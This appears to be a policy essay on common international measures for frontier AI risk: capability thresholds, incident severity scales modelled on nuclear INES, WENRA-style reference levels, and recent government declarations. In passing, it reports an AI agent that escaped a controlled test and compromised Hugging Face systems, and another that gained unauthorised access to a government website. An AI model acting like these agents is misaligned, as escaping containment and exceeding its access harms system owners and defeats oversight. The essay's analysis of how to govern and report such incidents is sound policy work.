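A model with a 5% success rate would show no successes in ten runs about 60% of the time. Two laboratories that each tested it ten times would reach opposite verdicts in 48% of cases. The number of runs implicitly sets an acceptance value, so governments would have to negotiate it as carefully as the rule itself.

They could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. With ten runs, that takes three successes, so Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold and GPT-5.5, with two, would not. A more cautious rule would require the developer to show that the upper end was below 5%. That takes 72 failures in a row, which would have cost roughly $6,000 with Claude Opus 4.6.

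Anterola and colleagues prefer the line at zero because any other rate would be harder to defend, and because no model had completed the attack before 2026. That argument was good in the spring, but by December the leading models were beating a much harder range, so the rule would cover all of them and no longer separate them. The proposal includes higher steps for models that can find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that can break into well-defended targets. Governments would need to keep adding steps, and somebody would need the power to enforce them.

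### A minimum threshold for automated research

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues avoid estimating harm and measure the pace of progress. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. If a company's latest model scores $C_n$ at time $t_n$, and an earlier one scored $C_{n-k}$ at least three months before, the company has crossed the threshold when

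$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \ge 5r_0$$

where $r_0$ is the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

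Outsiders can apply this rule to published scores without having to ask a company how its researchers work. However, Anthropic calculates its scores from its own selection of tests, so they are not comparable with other companies' scores until everyone uses the same selection. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress for a year, and Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent. A company makes 24 months of ordinary progress in 12 months at double speed, or 15 months of progress in three months at five times the speed. Either way, it ends up 12 months ahead of the trend.

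But a rule based only on the faster pace misses slower accelerations that last. A company that moved at three times the trend for a year would end up 24 months ahead, twice as far as either threshold allows, without triggering the rule. A better minimum might count the months gained over the trend, regardless of speed.

The rule also measures progress only after it has happened. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview by the time it had a score, and any speedup from using the model in research was still to come. A company might also progress faster because it bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever the cause, since all the other risks would grow with it.

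### Classifying incidents first

Governments may find it easier to agree on how bad an event was than on how likely the next one is. Nuclear regulators rate severity on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 and about 80 countries use. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are at level 0.

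Officials in the country where an event happens rate it on three grounds: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and failures of safety measures that caused no harm. The event's rating is the highest of the three. A near miss can therefore appear on the scale even if no radiation escapes.

The ratings have often caused arguments. On 12 March 2011 Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4. Three days later the head of France's nuclear regulator put it at level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Much of the delay came from poor information about damaged reactors that nobody could enter, but a government rating its own accident also has a reason to start low. The final rating was the same as Chernobyl's, although Japan estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive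 material.

Level 5 of the International Nuclear Event Scale includes both Three Mile Island, which destroyed much of a reactor core but killed nobody, and a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which four people died after scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Both ratings follow the rules, but the scale combines harm to people with damage to equipment, so the level alone doesn't show how much of each occurred. The IAEA advises against using the scale to compare safety between countries.

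INES still serves its main purpose of letting officials and journalists abroad understand quickly how serious an event is. Of the elements of a common measure, it has definitions of the harms and a procedure for grading them. It has no acceptance value, because it does not specify how many level 2 events a country may have.

A similar scale for AI would have many incidents to rate. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke out of a controlled test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with health insurance statistics. Either event might rate near the bottom of a scale based only on damage, but the first would rate much higher on a scale based on the failure of safeguards, because the agent escaped the environment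 built to contain it. The example of INES suggests rating incidents on both grounds and publishing both results.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. The company wants international standards for classifying incidents, both in tests before release and in real use, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). National AI safety institutes would help set these standards, working through the American institute, CAISI. China might find CAISI's role hard to accept.

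Five days earlier, OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment in its own models. It released six reports from the previous six months with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against its intentions. Voluntary reports like these are useful for developing a scale, since reviewers could practise rating them and see where they disagree.

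Counts of the problems that companies find in their models' work are a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two developers each have 100 problems a year. One monitors all its models' work and finds 80, while the other monitors a tenth of it and finds 8. The second company would look ten times as safe only because it monitored less. Regulators would need to know how much activity each company had monitored, and they would have to avoid punishing companies for finding problems.

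The United States and China have discussed a narrower arrangement. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked in September about a dialogue in which each country would notify the other when an AI incident posed a national security risk. Both governments would need a similar idea of what counts as such a risk, or each might fail to report incidents that the other considered alarming.

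Nuclear history suggests that governments could start with a rough common measure. Soviet officials did not warn other countries about Chernobyl in April 1986, and the first alarm abroad came from a Swedish power plant that detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments had written and adopted a treaty on early notification. It covers releases that may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiation safety, but it sets no numerical threshold.

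An AI agreement would lack the kind of outside detection that the Swedish plant provided. Other countries can detect a radioactive cloud even if the government responsible stays silent, but a company whose network an AI agent has broken into may never learn whose model did it. Notification would therefore depend much more on the honesty of those responsible.

### Letting reviews produce the measures

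Western Europe's nuclear regulators built common requirements by comparing their existing practices. In 1999 they founded an association, WENRA, whose experts went through the IAEA's standards and the strictest national rules and drafted "reference levels", specific requirements that every member should meet. By 2006 they had nearly 300, on 18 subjects such as emergency procedures, training and the use of PSA.

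Each of 17 countries then scored itself twice on every reference level, once for its written rules and once for what its plants did in practice. An A meant the country met the requirement, a B meant it differed but could justify the difference on safety grounds, and a C meant it needed to change. Regulators from other countries checked the scores and challenged generous ones. They found more gaps in the written rules than in the plants, so many operators were already doing things their governments had never required.

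The regulators published the results, asked industry for comments, revised the reference levels and promised to remove the gaps by 2010. Most of the changes were in place by then, though some countries finished late. Because the reference levels were not law, each regulator had to write them into its own country's rules.

Most of WENRA's reference levels are process standards, but in 2014 it added a once-in-10,000-years value for natural hazards. The stress test reviewers had recommended this value after finding that countries calculated floods and earthquakes in different ways.

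AI reviewers could set reference levels in a similar way. Anthropic's discovery of an eleven-month gap in its screening programs suggests that the first could be a monthly check that the safeguards cover all live traffic. A company that does this would get an A. One that does not, but lets nobody outside use its models, might justify a B, and one with millions of users and no checks would get a C. After visiting ten developers, reviewers would know whether a monthly check was realistic and could tighten or relax the requirement.

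In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that the UN develop a "common reference baseline" for safety from existing documents, including the Seoul commitments, the G7 code of conduct and international engineering standards. They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The existing documents would supply many process standards for the baseline, but no agreed thresholds.

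WENRA had advantages that AI reviewers would not have. Its members were regulators with legal power over the plants, their countries used similar reactors, and they had decades of IAEA standards to copy. Most countries have no regulator for frontier AI, and the institutes that test models usually cannot order a company to do anything. WENRA also took seven years to produce its first full set of scores. AI reviewers would have to begin with perhaps 20 requirements instead of 300, and revise them every few months.

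### What governments have signed

In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

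Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How gave a more practical version three days later. Lee reports that Tan thought countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on what to measure, when extra safeguards should start and how to report incidents.

The second text came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They commit to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way but do not firmly commit to doing so. The United States, China, Google and Meta signed neither text.

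The two texts presuppose different parts of a common measure.

| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Serious risks to safety and security, with no list | Misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and loss of control |
| Agreed way to measure it | Common standards, still to be developed | Common tests and comparable results, still to be developed |
| Acceptance value | Capability thresholds, with no levels given | Standards that national authorities set or recognise |

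The Paris signatories can make progress without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They need comparable tests, and they name the international network of AI institutes as a body that could help. The signatories could extend the network's guidance to tests of AI agents. If they succeed, a British and a Japanese reviewer would report the same result for a model, though their governments might disagree about releasing it.

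The September call depends on a common threshold, because an institution cannot convene anyone until it knows which results cross that threshold. The threshold could be fairly crude, since a false alarm would only lead governments to hold an unneeded meeting, whereas under a rule that blocked releases it would keep a company's product off the market. For example, one success in ten runs on a simulated network might be enough reason for officials to talk, even though it would be a poor reason to ban a model.

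Relying on each developer's own threshold would not work even for deciding when to call a meeting. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 would have triggered a meeting but Mythos Preview would not have, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.
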